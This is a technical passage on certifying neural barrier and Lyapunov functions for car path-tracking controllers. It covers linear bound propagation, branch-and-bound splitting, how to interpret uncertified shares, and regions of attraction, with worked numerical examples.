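Linear bound propagation avoids much of the splitting. For each quantity in the calculation, it keeps two linear functions of the state, one never above the quantity and one never below it. In the large cell, d' = 2 sin θ lies between 2θ − 0.009 and 2θ + 0.009. Adding θ' = −d − 2θ cancels the terms in θ before any numbers replace the variables, so d' + θ' lies between −d − 0.009 and −d + 0.009.

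Products need one more tool, because the product of two linear functions is not linear. If p is at most p_U and q is at most q_U, then (p_U − p)(q_U − q) is never negative, and multiplying out gives

pq ≥ p_U q + q_U p − p_U q_U

This is one of the McCormick inequalities. Another uses the lower limits p_L and q_L in the same way, and a further two bound the product from above. For the large cell, write p for the slope of B. Its upper limit is −0.495, and those of d' and θ' are 0.591 and −0.1. Applying the inequality to both products and adding gives

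L_f B ≥ −0.495 (d' + θ') + 0.491 p + 0.243

Since d' + θ' is at most −0.691 and p is at least −0.978, L_f B is at least about 0.1, so the large cell is certified without splitting. However, the bound depends on which inequality is used. The version with lower limits gives −0.53 again, and the average of the two versions gives about −0.1.

Li and colleagues explain how to do this for any function built from simple operations. Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, represents the function as a computation graph, in which each node performs one operation, such as addition, sine or tanh. It replaces every nonlinear operation with an upper and a lower line. For example, if the input z of a ReLU unit ranges from −1 to 3, its output is at most 0.75(z + 1) and at least αz, for any α between 0 and 1. The best α depends on the rest of the network, and the α in the verifier's name refers to its ability to adjust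 this value to tighten the final bound.

The calculation runs backwards from the output. At each node, it substitutes the upper or the lower line, depending on the sign of the coefficient, until only a linear function of the state remains. The minimum of that function over a box lies at a corner, so it is easy to find. A pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

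The verifier bounds a gradient by adding the steps of the chain rule to the graph as extra nodes. The car's equations, the controller and B can then go into a single graph, so a variable that affects several of them is treated as the same variable in each. The supported operations include division, tangent and arctangent, so the verifier can handle the dynamic model with its tyre slip angles.

CROWN, the original method for linear bounds, dates from 2018, and Weng, who co-wrote the path-tracking study, helped develop it. Even so, the formulas in the study bound the gradient of B with intervals and combine it with the dynamics through an interval product. Linear bounds would probably certify some cells like the one above that the interval calculation leaves undecided.

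Kranzlmüller and colleagues enclose the gradient and the dynamics in zonotopes rather than intervals or lines. Zonotopes are shapes with parallel opposite sides that can slant to follow a relation between variables. For Lyapunov functions, *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) bounds how fast the gradient can change and uses Taylor expansions, on the grounds that interval methods often give useless bounds over large regions.

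### Splitting where the bounds are loose

Even linear bounds are too loose over a large enough box. Branch-and-bound splits only the boxes whose bounds are too loose. In Li and colleagues' procedure, the verifier first looks for a counterexample by starting from many states and following the gradient towards lower values of F. If that fails, it computes a linear bound over the whole box. If the bound is not positive, it cuts the box in two and treats each half in the same way, still looking for counterexamples. It reports success once every piece is certified and failure as soon as it finds a violating state. If time runs out first, the result is inconclusive.

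The verifier also has to choose which variable to split. It can use the linear lower bound already computed for the box, multiplying the absolute value of each variable's coefficient by the box's width in that variable and splitting the variable with the largest product. The product measures how much each variable affects the bound, so variables in different units can be compared. This rule is better than halving the longest side, which is simpler but compares metres with radians.

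The verifier can instead split on the state of a ReLU unit. If the unit's input can be positive or negative within the box, the verifier treats "on" and "off" as separate cases. *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that this may achieve little by itself, because linear bounds handle each unit separately and the assumption about one unit isn't applied to the others. α,β-CROWN addresses this by adding each assumption to the bound with an adjustable weight, the β in its name. Li and colleagues' control examples split the system state instead, which is natural when it has only a few variables.

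The boundary of the safe set is a curve or a curved surface, but the verifier accepts only boxes. Li and colleagues therefore use it to prove that, for every state in a box enclosing the safe set, either B is negative or the relaxed barrier condition L_f B ≥ −γB holds. States outside the safe set satisfy the first alternative, so the verifier doesn't have to find the boundary. But the relaxed condition must also hold throughout the interior of the safe set, which is a stronger requirement than the one Qin and colleagues check near the boundary.

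Splitting works when the true minimum of L_f B is positive, because the bounds approach the true values as the cells shrink. Cells that contain a point where L_f B is exactly zero, as it is at two boundary points of the toy car's disc, stay undecided however small they are.

### From hand calculation to larger networks

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) combines these ingredients into a verifier for barrier networks with tanh or other smooth units. The verifier has to bound both the gradient of the network and the dynamics of the system.

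In a network with several layers, the gradient is a product of matrices, one per layer. Each matrix contains the layer's weights multiplied by the slopes of its units. Vertovec and colleagues enclose each slope between two lines, then multiply the matrices one at a time, starting from the output and using McCormick inequalities to bound every product of entries. This gives each component of the gradient a lower and an upper bound that are linear in the state.

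The method bounds the dynamics f with a first-order Taylor expansion and a guaranteed remainder. The expansion replaces f with its tangent at the centre of the cell, and a bound on the second derivatives limits the error. In the worked example, the second derivative of 2 sin θ is at most 0.591 in absolute value on the large cell. The remainder is at most ½ × 0.591 × 0.3², or 0.027, so 2 sin θ lies within 0.027 of 2θ. On the small cell the remainder is only 0.001. If the dynamics are themselves a neural network, linear bound propagation supplies the upper and lower linear bounds instead.

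A last round of McCormick inequalities bounds the product of the gradient and the dynamics. Vertovec and colleagues always average the upper-limit and lower-limit versions of these inequalities. They mention that adjusting the mix for each cell could tighten the bounds, but they keep it fixed for simplicity. In the worked example, the fixed average would leave the large cell undecided, whereas the upper-limit version certifies it. Their method would then split the cell and continue, which takes extra computing time.

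They use simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) instead of boxes. They argue that the barrier condition ties the variables together, so cuts parallel to the axes are often inefficient. When neither the proof nor the search for a violation succeeds on a simplex, they split it in two across its longest edge. The smallest simplices end up where B or the barrier condition is close to zero, and large ones are enough elsewhere.

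Vertovec and colleagues compared their method with dReal, a solver for real-number formulas that can include functions such as sine and tanh. Both verified the same trained networks. Every network in the table passed their method's check over the whole state space.

| Hidden layers | Regions examined | Vertovec and colleagues | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
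| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

When both methods finished, the new one was more than 300 times faster. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, because the new method runs on a graphics processor and solvers such as dReal make little use of one. But the processor was a consumer model with 6 GB of memory, so the speed did not depend on expensive equipment. dReal is still useful as a second check, and *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) verifies its examples with both dReal and α,β-CROWN.

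Four of the networks have the same two layers of 64 units, yet their verification times range from under two seconds to 36 minutes, so the system being verified can affect the time far more than the size of the network does. The benchmarks have two to four state variables, and none includes tyre forces. One models an unmanned aircraft with a constant speed and a heading, which closely resembles the kinematic car. The barrier network of Qin and colleagues, with a single layer of 256 units, is well within the range of sizes tested. A five-variable car at high speed would be a harder test.

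### Barrier networks with ReLU units

The graph of a ReLU network with two inputs is like a sheet of paper folded along straight lines. The gradient is constant on each flat piece and jumps at the folds. The safety boundary of such a barrier network is made of straight segments, with corners where it crosses the folds.

Shrinking a cell narrows the range of a tanh unit's slope, but not that of a ReLU unit that switches within the cell. A ReLU unit has slope 0 when off and 1 when on, so the bounds on its slope stay at 0 and 1 however small the cell is. Exactly at the switch, the unit has no ordinary derivative, and Shi and colleagues allow every value from 0 to 1. This keeps the gradient bounds correct, but where several units switch close together, the bounds include combinations of slopes that never occur.

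The missing derivative is also a problem for the proof, because the usual argument for invariance relies on the rate of change of B at the boundary, which may not exist at a fold. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, say that treating the ReLU's derivative as a step from 0 to 1, as earlier verifiers did, is not rigorous enough to prove invariance.

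They replace the derivative condition with one that needs no derivative at the folds. Suppose B(x) = w · x + b on a flat piece that contains a stretch of the boundary. The velocity f(x) must satisfy w · f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary state on that piece, including the ends it shares with neighbouring pieces, so at a corner it must satisfy the conditions of both adjoining pieces. Under mild assumptions about the shape of the set, the set is invariant if and only if this condition holds on every such piece. A violation therefore proves that the set is not invariant, which a failed interval bound cannot do.

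Ren and colleagues find the pieces by starting with one state where B is positive and one where it is negative, then repeatedly halving the line between them until they reach the boundary. They then follow the boundary from piece to piece across the folds, which finds every piece if the boundary is connected. On each piece, they use an optimiser to look for a violation. If it finds none, they use dReal to try to prove that none exists. Because dReal works with a small numerical tolerance, a violation it reports may not be real, but its proofs that no violation exists are reliable.

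The method settled all 24 test cases, some as valid and some as invalid. Its running time depended heavily on the number of variables. In a two-variable system, a network with 32 hidden units took about 4 seconds. In a six-variable system, a network with two layers of 12 units took over 8 hours. The method has to check every flat piece that meets the boundary, and the number of these pieces grows quickly with the number of variables and units.

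Qin and colleagues use tanh units in B, so it has no folds. Their controller has ReLU units, but L_f B depends on the controller's output, which is continuous, and not on the controller's slope. The barrier condition is therefore defined at every state. The controller's slope matters when the dynamics have to be estimated from samples.

### Proved and estimated dynamics

Every bound in the worked example uses the car's equations. Qin and colleagues want a method that also works with a black-box simulator, so they estimate the dynamics in all three of their environments instead. They measure the velocity at the centre of a cell from one short simulated step, then repeat the measurement with the starting state shifted by the cell's half-width in one variable at a time. From the differences, they estimate how the velocity changes with each variable and extend that estimate in a straight line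 across the cell. They assume that the curvature this misses (the second-order terms) is small enough for a slight widening of the range to cover.

Widening the range to account for a proven limit on the curvature would make it a rigorous bound. Vertovec and colleagues do this with Taylor remainders. Without such a limit, the range is an estimate, and a cell's certificate is valid only if the assumption behind that estimate holds there. The gradient bounds on B are rigorous either way, because they come directly from the network's weights.

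A ReLU controller can break the assumption, because its slope may change abruptly inside a cell. Suppose the steering law in the worked example becomes

tan δ = −0.5d − θ + 7 max(0, 1 − d)

The new term is zero whenever d is at least 1. In the small cell, the sampling procedure measures the velocity at (1, 0), (1.1, 0) and (1, 0.1), so the new controller gives the same velocities as the old one at all three points. The estimated lower bound is still 0.41, and the cell passes. But the same cell contains the boundary point d = 0.9, θ = 0.1, where d' is 0.2 and θ' is 0.3. L_f B is about −0.46 there, and the car leaves the safe set. Such a sharp kink is unlikely in a well-trained controller, but a milder one could still cause an unsafe cell to pass if its estimated bound is only just positive.

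A guaranteed Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the velocity can change between nearby states, would prevent this error. With the new steering law, θ' can differ from its value at the centre by up to 1.7 within the small cell, so its range is −2.7 to 0.7. The lower bound on L_f B becomes negative and the cell stays undecided. Vertovec and colleagues suggest using such a constant for dynamics without an explicit formula. For TORCS, however, the constant would have to come from an assumption or a study of the simulator's code.

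Computing derivatives exactly at sampled states doesn't bound them over a whole cell either. *Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation* (2026) gives a method for calculating L_f B exactly at a point. One test checked a control barrier function on a grid over an angle and its rate of change. With rates up to 1.5 rad/s, at least one permitted command satisfied the barrier condition at each of the 27,486 grid points in the safe set. With rates up to 3 rad/s, no permitted command satisfied it at 1,797 of 25,036 points. The grid exposed these violations, but the paper doesn't claim that its simulations verify invariance.

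Rigorous bounds on the dynamics are possible for the kinematic car, because the equations and the controller's weights are known and α,β-CROWN supports every operation involved. The dynamic model's equations are also known, but its B depends only on d and θ. A proof would have to cover every combination of forward speed, sideways speed and yaw rate that the car could have at those values, so each two-variable cell would become a five-variable box. Some of these boxes could not be certified however tight the bounds, because they include states where the car is sliding and may really leave the safe set.

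## Drawing the region map and measuring its uncertified share

A bound on L_f B covers one cell at a time, so Qin and colleagues build the map from a grid over the states around the safety boundary. In every cell, they compute a lower bound B_L and an upper bound B_U on B itself. They keep the cells where B_L < 0 < B_U, which may contain part of the boundary, and drop the others because B has the same sign throughout each of them. Then they check L_f B on the cells they kept. Their plots show the certified parts of the boundary in blue or green and everything else in red.

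### Certified, refuted and undecided cells

The check of a cell can end in three ways:

- Certified: the lower bound on L_f B is positive, so the barrier condition holds at every state in the cell.
- Refuted: someone has found a state in the cell where B = 0 and L_f B is zero or negative.
- Undecided: the lower bound is not positive, but nobody has found such a state.

α,β-CROWN reports the same three outcomes for a whole region, which Li and colleagues list as "verified", "falsified" and "unknown". Because it stops at the first violating state, engineers who want a map have to run it on each cell separately.

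Qin and colleagues colour both refuted and undecided cells red and call the red share a "violation rate". But a cell can be red because the car leaves the safe set there or because the bounds are too loose. In the worked example with the strip, a car with a 1 m wheelbase drives at 2 m/s under the steering law tan δ = −0.5d − θ, and one edge of the safe set runs along d + θ = 1. If the wheels can turn no more than 20° either way, they are at that limit whenever a car on this edge points outwards. The car then turns back into the strip only if sin θ < tan 20°, which means a heading error below 0.37 radians (21°).

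| Steering limit | Cell centre (d, θ) | Half-width | Lower bound on L_f B | Lowest L_f B on the boundary in the cell | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1.0, 0) | 0.3 | −0.53 | 0.66 | undecided |
| 20° | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.31 | certified |
| 20° | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.1 | −0.12 | −0.05 | refuted |
| 20° | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 | −0.45 | −0.37 | refuted |

A two-colour map shows three of these four cells in red. In the large cell, the controller does nothing wrong, and dividing the cell into smaller ones is enough to certify it. In the two refuted cells, the car leaves the safe set. Retraining the controller would not help there because the wheels are already turned as far as they go. The engineers have to choose a smaller safe set instead. If the network had steered too gently, more training might have fixed the problem.

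Finer cells help distinguish these cases. Cutting the cell around (0.7, 0.3) into quarters certifies the stretch of boundary with heading errors below 0.3 and leaves only the rest uncertified. With further cuts, the red part of the edge shrinks towards the stretch where the car really fails, which begins at 0.37. Halving the cells can therefore serve as a simple test for any region map. If most of the red disappears, the bounds were too loose, but if the red share hardly changes, the likely cause is the controller or the choice of boundary.

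A targeted search can find a violation in a cell sooner. L_f B is 0.13 at the centre of the cell around (0.7, 0.3), so checking only centres would miss the violation elsewhere in the cell. The gradient search in α,β-CROWN, which moves states that leave the cell back into it, would move towards θ = 0.4, where L_f B is about −0.05.

Vertovec and colleagues can also refute a cell using bounds alone. They compute both a lower and an upper bound on the barrier condition. If the upper bound is negative at a state where B is not negative, the condition certainly fails there.

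A state refutes the condition of Qin and colleagues only if it lies on the boundary. Just inside the boundary, L_f B may be negative without harm, because a car may approach the boundary as long as it turns back in time. The counterexample rule that Qin and colleagues use for retraining does not distinguish these states from states on the boundary, so on a map it would label some harmless cells as refuted. To check such a cell, one can locate the boundary within it by the line-halving method of Ren and colleagues and evaluate L_f B there.

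Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, drew a comparable map for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The state consists of the aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line and its heading error, and the aircraft moves at 5 m/s under a kinematic model like the car's. For each cell, they compute which cells the aircraft could be in one time step later. They then work backwards from the cells off the runway and flag every cell from which some chain of steps leads there. They call the flagged cells inconclusive because the computed sets of next cells can include some that the aircraft can't reach. The unflagged cells are guaranteed safe for every image their image generator can produce.

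### The almost-barrier function and ε

Qin and colleagues define the uncertified share through a relaxed kind of barrier function. Let Z be the safety boundary, the set of states where B = 0, and let ε be a number from 0 up to but not including 1. B is an ε-barrier function, or almost-barrier function, if there is a set of states C such that

1. B(x) ≥ 0 at every safe state,
2. B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state,
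3. L_f B(x) > 0 at every state of Z outside C, and
4. area(C ∩ Z) / area(Z) ≤ ε.

"Area" has its ordinary meaning when there are three state variables, because Z is then a surface. With two state variables, Z is a curve, so the ratio compares lengths.

C must contain every boundary state where the condition fails, but it may contain others. The uncertified region of a map can therefore serve as C, and its share of the boundary is a valid ε. A smaller ε may also be valid for the same function and controller. For example, if a longer computation certifies half of the red part of the boundary, the measured ε halves even though the car drives as before.

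The definition with ε = 0 is still slightly weaker than the original, because it allows C to contain isolated points, which have no length or area. The toy car's disc therefore satisfies it, since L_f B is zero at only two boundary points. On a grid, the cells around those points stay undecided, so the measured share is positive at every resolution but shrinks towards zero as the grid is refined.

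Qin and colleagues state that for any larger ε, an almost-barrier function no longer implies safety in the standard sense, because the car may leave the safe set through C. Convergence guarantees tolerate the corresponding relaxation better, because a Lyapunov function that rises temporarily can fall again later, whereas a car that crosses the safety boundary has already violated the safety claim. *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems* (2018) proves that a system still converges to a smaller set when its Lyapunov function fails to decrease on a region of small enough volume. The proof bounds how much the function can rise while a trajectory passes through that region.

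### How ε depends on units

The area in the definition mixes metres with radians. Suppose the safe set is a rectangle with d between −1 m and 1 m and θ between −0.5 and 0.5 radians, and the whole side at d = 1 m is uncertified while the other three sides are certified. The uncertified side is 1 radian long, and the sides at θ = ±0.5 are each 2 m long.

| Units | Length of the uncertified side | Length of the whole boundary | ε |
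|---|---|---|---|
| centimetres and radians | 1 | 1 + 1 + 200 + 200 = 402 | 0.25% |
| metres and radians | 1 | 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 16.7% |
| metres and degrees | 57.3 | 57.3 + 57.3 + 2 + 2 = 118.6 | 48% |

The car, the controller and the map are the same in every row. Without the units, a published ε could mean almost anything.

One remedy is to first divide each variable by a reference value. Dividing d by 1 m and θ by 0.5 radians turns the rectangle into a square, and ε becomes 25%. The reference values are still a choice, but readers can see them and convert the result.

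Counting cells instead of measuring lengths also removes the units, but makes the share depend on the grid. If a grid with 150 cells per axis covers distances up to 1.5 m and headings up to 0.75 radians either way, the uncertified side crosses 100 of about 400 boundary cells, or 25%. If the same number of cells covers headings up to 1.5 radians, the side crosses 50 of about 300, or 16.7%. Direction matters too. With square cells, a diagonal stretch of boundary crosses about 41% more cells than a stretch of the same length parallel to an axis. Qin and colleagues define ε by area and report the verified part of the boundary as a percentage, but they do not explain how they convert cells into area.

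### Three experiments that do not form a ranking

Qin and colleagues trained and checked a separate controller and barrier function in each of their three environments.

| Environment | Speed | Variables in B | Grid cells | Certified | Uncertified (ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic model | 30 m/s | 3 (d, θ, speed) | 742,500 | 99.05% | 0.95% |
| Dynamic model with sideways slip | 10 m/s | 2 (d, θ) | 22,500 | 86.4% | 13.6% |
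| TORCS | 20 m/s | 2 (d, θ) | 22,500 | 91.14% | 8.86% |

The figures do not show that realistic tyres add about ten percentage points to the uncertified share, or that the TORCS controller is safer than the one in the dynamic model.

The three percentages are shares of different things. The kinematic figure is a share of a surface whose area combines metres, radians and metres per second, while the other two are shares of curves. The percentages also don't account for the size of the safe set. A network that fails on 14% of the boundary of a wide set may drive better than one that fails on 9% of the boundary of a narrow set.

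The checks also differ in that the kinematic result covers the whole state, while the other two depend on speeds that Qin and colleagues filled in from recorded runs. They say the limited choice of starting states in TORCS makes certification much harder, yet TORCS has a higher certified share than the dynamic model. The higher share might come from better driving, an easier boundary, the 147 extra rounds of retraining or errors in the estimated dynamics, but the experiments were not designed to separate these.

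The kinematic model, which has no tyre slip, runs at the highest speed, and the dynamic model, which includes it, runs at the lowest, so even the speeds don't fit the obvious reading. A useful comparison would change one thing at a time, such as the speed in the dynamic model, and keep the safe set, the axis scaling and the cell size fixed. It would also need separate counts of refuted and undecided cells, which Qin and colleagues do not give for any of the three environments.

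The two-variable percentages are also computed from few cells. The total of 22,500 cells is consistent with a 150 by 150 grid. A convex closed curve crosses each grid line at most twice, so it passes through at most about 600 cells. If the boundary in the dynamic model is roughly convex, the uncertified 13.6% of it is at most about 80 cells, few enough for engineers to inspect one by one.

### Stanley and MPC inside the network's boundary

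Qin and colleagues compared the controllers in both the kinematic and the dynamic model. On the evaluation path, the car never left the learned boundary under the neural controller in either model, but it did under Stanley and MPC. They also started runs from random states inside the boundary and measured the unsafe rate, the share of runs that leave the boundary. The neural controller had the lowest rate, and they consider its low rate consistent with the small uncertified part of the boundary.

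Another controller can cross a boundary fitted to the neural one and still drive well, so "unsafe" is too strong a word. For example, under the steering law tan δ = −(d + θ), the toy car never leaves the ellipse d² + dθ + θ² ≤ ½. Suppose it starts on the edge of the ellipse, 53 cm from the path and pointing 46° back towards it, but uses the sharper law tan δ = −(2d + θ). It leaves the ellipse at once, because it turns even more steeply towards the path than it would under the original law. It then crosses the path, swings out about 26 cm on the other side and settles. The car is never further from the path than it was at the start, yet this run would count towards the sharper controller's unsafe rate.

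To compare the controllers fairly, Qin and colleagues could have trained a barrier function for each one and compared the sizes of the certified sets. Counting how often the car leaves the road under each controller would be simpler, since the edge of the road is the same for all of them.

### What a grid costs

At 150 cells per axis, a grid over two variables has 150² = 22,500 cells, and one over the five variables of the dynamic model would have 150⁵, or about 7.6 × 10¹⁰. The kinematic grid has 742,500 cells, which would fit 150 by 150 by 33. Using 150 cells on all three axes would take 3,375,000.

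In their fastest run, Vertovec and colleagues examined about 1,400 regions per second on a consumer graphics processor. At that rate, checking a five-variable grid would take about 20 months. But most of its cells lie away from the boundary and need only a quick check of the sign of B. A convex boundary would cross at most about 5 billion cells, and checking those would take about six weeks. A larger computer could shorten this considerably. But halving the cell width multiplies the number of boundary cells by 2 with two variables and by 16 with five, so using finer cells to resolve an undecided region soon requires a lot of computation.

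Branch-and-bound reduces computation by splitting only the cells that need it. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) applies it to boxes, and Vertovec and colleagues apply it to simplices. It saves a lot of computation when the condition holds by a wide margin over most of the boundary, but much less when L_f B is close to zero along a long stretch.

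A grid over the inputs is impractical for camera images. The taxiing network of Katz and colleagues receives 8 by 16 pixels, and even dividing the brightness range of each of the 128 pixels in two would give 2¹²⁸, about 3 × 10³⁸, cells. They avoid this by training a second network to generate runway images from the aircraft's two state variables and two numbers that account for other variation, such as the visibility of the centre-line markings. Joining the two networks gives a controller with four inputs.

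Some systems avoid the exponential growth. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) certifies systems with up to 13,659 state variables using only queries to a simulator. Under mild assumptions about the partition, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of variables. The method requires a monotone system, in which raising any state variable never lowers any variable at the next step, so checking a few extreme states of a cell covers all the states between them.

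A car under a path-tracking controller is not monotone. If it were, then of two cars with the same heading, the one further to the left of the path would still point at least as far left as the other a moment later. A good tracking controller steers that car more sharply to the right, so it ends up pointing further right than the other. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, so their approach might still help with cars. Their benchmarks are systems such as traffic flow, power grids and networks of oscillators.

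### What to publish with a region map

A region is more useful than a percentage to engineers who need a guarantee. In *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025) compute a set of states on which a shallow network is provably a barrier function. The single-layer networks of Qin and colleagues are shallow in this sense, but applying the method to them would also require a reliable model of the car.

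Anyone who publishes an uncertified share should give readers enough information to interpret it and repeat the calculation:

- The controller, the model of the car, the range of speeds and road curvatures, the inputs to B, and the source of the values for any variables that B does not receive.
- The range of the grid, the cell width in each variable, and the rule or time limit for splitting cells.
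- Separate shares for certified, refuted and undecided cells, with a violating state for each refuted cell so that others can replay it in a simulator.
- The scaling of each axis, whether the share measures area or counts cells, and what it is a share of. Vertovec and colleagues report the certified share of the state space, not of the boundary. If 80 of 600 boundary cells fail on a grid of 22,500, they make up 13% of the boundary but only 0.4% of the grid.
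- Whether the bounds on the car's motion are proven or estimated from simulated steps.
- The distance and heading errors at which the uncertified stretches lie, and the largest distance error anywhere in the safe set, so that readers can compare it with the edge of the road.

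## Certifying that the car returns to the path: regions of attraction

A barrier function can prove that the car stays inside a set, but not that it returns to the path. If the set is wide enough, a car could weave half a metre to either side of the path forever and still satisfy every barrier condition. To prove that the car returns, engineers use a Lyapunov function, a function of the car's state that is positive away from the target state, usually d = 0 and θ = 0, and decreases as the car moves towards it.

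### What a Lyapunov function proves

A Lyapunov function V meets three conditions in a region around the target:

1. V(x) = 0 at the target.
2. V(x) > 0 at every other state.
3. L_f V(x) < 0 at every other state.

Digital controllers issue commands at fixed intervals, so many studies treat time as a series of steps. The third condition then becomes V(x_next) < V(x), where x_next is the state one step after x.

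The toy car with the steering law tan δ = −(d + θ) has a simple Lyapunov function, V = d² + dθ + θ². Its barrier function was ½ − V, and the same algebra gives

L_f V = −v [ V + (2d + θ)(θ − sin θ) ]

Inside the ellipse V ≤ ½, the second term in the bracket is at most V/12, so V falls at a rate of at least 0.9vV. At 2 m/s, a car that starts anywhere in the ellipse, up to 82 cm from the path, is within 6 cm of it three seconds later, whereas the barrier function alone guarantees only that the car stays within 82 cm.

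The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop returns to its target. Engineers can rarely compute its exact shape, so they certify part of it. They check the conditions in some region, then look for a number c such that the set of states with V < c lies inside that region. Because V only falls, a car that starts in this set cannot leave it. A car that starts in the checked region at a higher value of V has no such guarantee, because it can leave the region while V is still falling and enter states where engineers have not checked the conditions.

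Proving return takes more work than proving containment, because V must fall throughout the set, whereas the barrier condition applies only at the boundary. Containment is enough when the planner only needs a bound on the car's distance from the path. Return matters when the errors can jump, for instance when the planner switches to a new path or the car corrects its estimate of its own position. A car at the edge of its safe set has no room for such a jump, so it helps to have proof that the car will be near the path again within three seconds.

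A car that converges to the path can still leave its lane on the way. If the toy car starts on the path but points 40° away from it, it swings out about 37 cm before it returns. To guarantee that the car stays in its lane, the certified set itself must lie inside the lane. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 85 cm to spare on each side, so the toy ellipse barely fits, even before accounting for the extra width of a car at an angle.

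### From a straight line to a circular benchmark

The 2019 paper *Neural Lyapunov Control*, by Chang, Roohi and Gao, made path tracking a benchmark for this kind of proof. They trained a network for V together with a linear controller and used dReal to search for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions.

Reed, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Verified Path Following Using Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, applied this training method to a physical one-eighth-scale car driving at 0.5 m/s in a motion-capture room. They verified V for a straight path, and the largest set they could certify extends 66 cm from it. Since V never exceeds its starting value, each starting state also has its own, tighter bound. A car that starts on the path with a heading error of −0.4 radians stays within 48 cm of the path on one side and 44 cm on the other.

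A proof for straight roads would be of little use by itself, but Reed and colleagues show that it also covers bends if the steering has enough in reserve. For a path whose radius is never smaller than R, the condition is

1/R ≤ (tan δ_max − tan δ_req) / (L + d_max)

Here δ_max is the largest angle the wheels can reach, δ_req is the largest angle the proof needs on a straight path, and d_max is the largest distance error in the region. The car uses part of its reserve to turn with the path, which leaves the straight-path problem. With δ_max = 45° and L = 0.3 m, the proof covers any path with a radius of at least 1.3 m, even if the radius keeps changing. (The test car's wheelbase was 34 cm, which raises the limit to about 1.4 m.)

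The car chose its steering by search rather than with a trained controller. At each step, its software simulated 31 steering angles one step ahead and chose the one with the lowest sum of V and a small penalty on steering. Without the penalty, it always chose full lock in one direction or the other, because that reduced V fastest, and the real car kept overshooting the path. The penalty makes the steering smoother, but it can favour an angle that does not reduce V, and the proof guarantees only that some angle does. The method still worked well on the real car, and even runs that started outside the certified set converged.

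In simulation, Reed and colleagues placed an obstacle just outside the certified distance and ran each controller 50 times. Their verified controller never hit the obstacle, and its worst deviation was 56 cm. An MPC controller with a low penalty on steering also avoided the obstacle every time, with a worst deviation of 54 cm, but one with a high penalty avoided it in 12 of the 50 runs. The verified controller therefore drove no more safely than a well-tuned MPC controller, but the engineers knew its maximum deviation in advance, whereas with MPC they had to find it by testing. The verified controller also needed less than 1 ms per command, against about 100 ms for MPC.

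*Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) defines the version of the benchmark that later studies use. The kinematic car follows a circle of radius 10 m at 2 m/s and receives a new command every 0.05 s. The studies compare the area of the certified set, in metres times radians.

| Method | Mean certified area | Successful runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
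| Linear controller with a quadratic V | 1.02 | succeeded | under 1 s |
| Polynomial V | 1.8 | succeeded | under 1 s |
| Chang, Roohi and Gao | 1.4 | 80% | 151 s |
| Wu and colleagues | 9 | 100% | 14 s |

The time for Wu and colleagues excludes about 155 seconds of reinforcement learning for the initial controller. The other three methods solved the continuous-time version of the problem, so the comparison is not exact, but that difference alone cannot explain a fivefold gap. Much of the gain came from the verifier. When Wu and colleagues replaced their verifier with dReal and started from the same reinforcement-learned controller, no run succeeded within ten minutes.

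### When one step jumps out of the checked box

In continuous time, the car's state has to cross the edge of the checked box to leave it. If V is at least 1 everywhere on the edge, a state that starts with V < 1 can never leave. In discrete time, the state can jump over the edge without landing on it.

Suppose the box ends 3 m from the path and a car 2.95 m out is driving straight outwards at 2 m/s. One step later it is 3.05 m out. If V drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the step satisfies the decrease condition. A neural V could easily be that low outside the box, where nobody trained it. The car started in the set V < 1, but it is now outside the box, where V may rise again, and it may never return to the path.

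Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, attribute this error to three earlier works, including those of Chang and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues. The criticism is wrong about both. Chang and colleagues work in continuous time, where the state cannot jump. Wu and colleagues describe the error and avoid it by taking the minimum of V over both the edge of the box and the states outside it that the car could reach in one step. The criticism applies at most to the third work, a 2021 paper that shares three authors with the 2024 one.

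The alternative that Yang and colleagues propose is valuable in any case. They choose a threshold ρ and a small constant κ, and require every state x in the box to meet at least one of two conditions:

- V(x) ≥ ρ.
- V(x_next) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and x_next is still in the box.

The certified set consists of the states in the box with V < ρ. From any of them, the next state is in the box and has a lower V, so it is also in the set. V shrinks by at least the fraction κ at every step, so the car converges to its target. States with V ≥ ρ need no check, which makes training and verification easier.

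Yang and colleagues illustrate the gain with a point in the plane that moves by x_next = x + 0.1u under the controller u = −x, so each step shrinks x to 0.9x. With V = |x|², κ = 0.1 and the square from −1 to 1 in both directions as the box, V falls to 0.81 of its value at each step and the point never leaves the square. The combined condition therefore certifies the whole square, which has an area of 4. The older rule requires a complete level set of V to fit inside the box, and the largest one is the circle of radius 1, with an area of 3.14. This rule leaves out the square's four corners, although the point returns to the origin from there too.

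For a car, the box can be chosen to end at the largest distance error at which the whole car is still in its lane. The combined condition then proves that the car returns to the path and is in its lane at every step on the way. At 2 m/s, the car moves at most 10 cm between steps.

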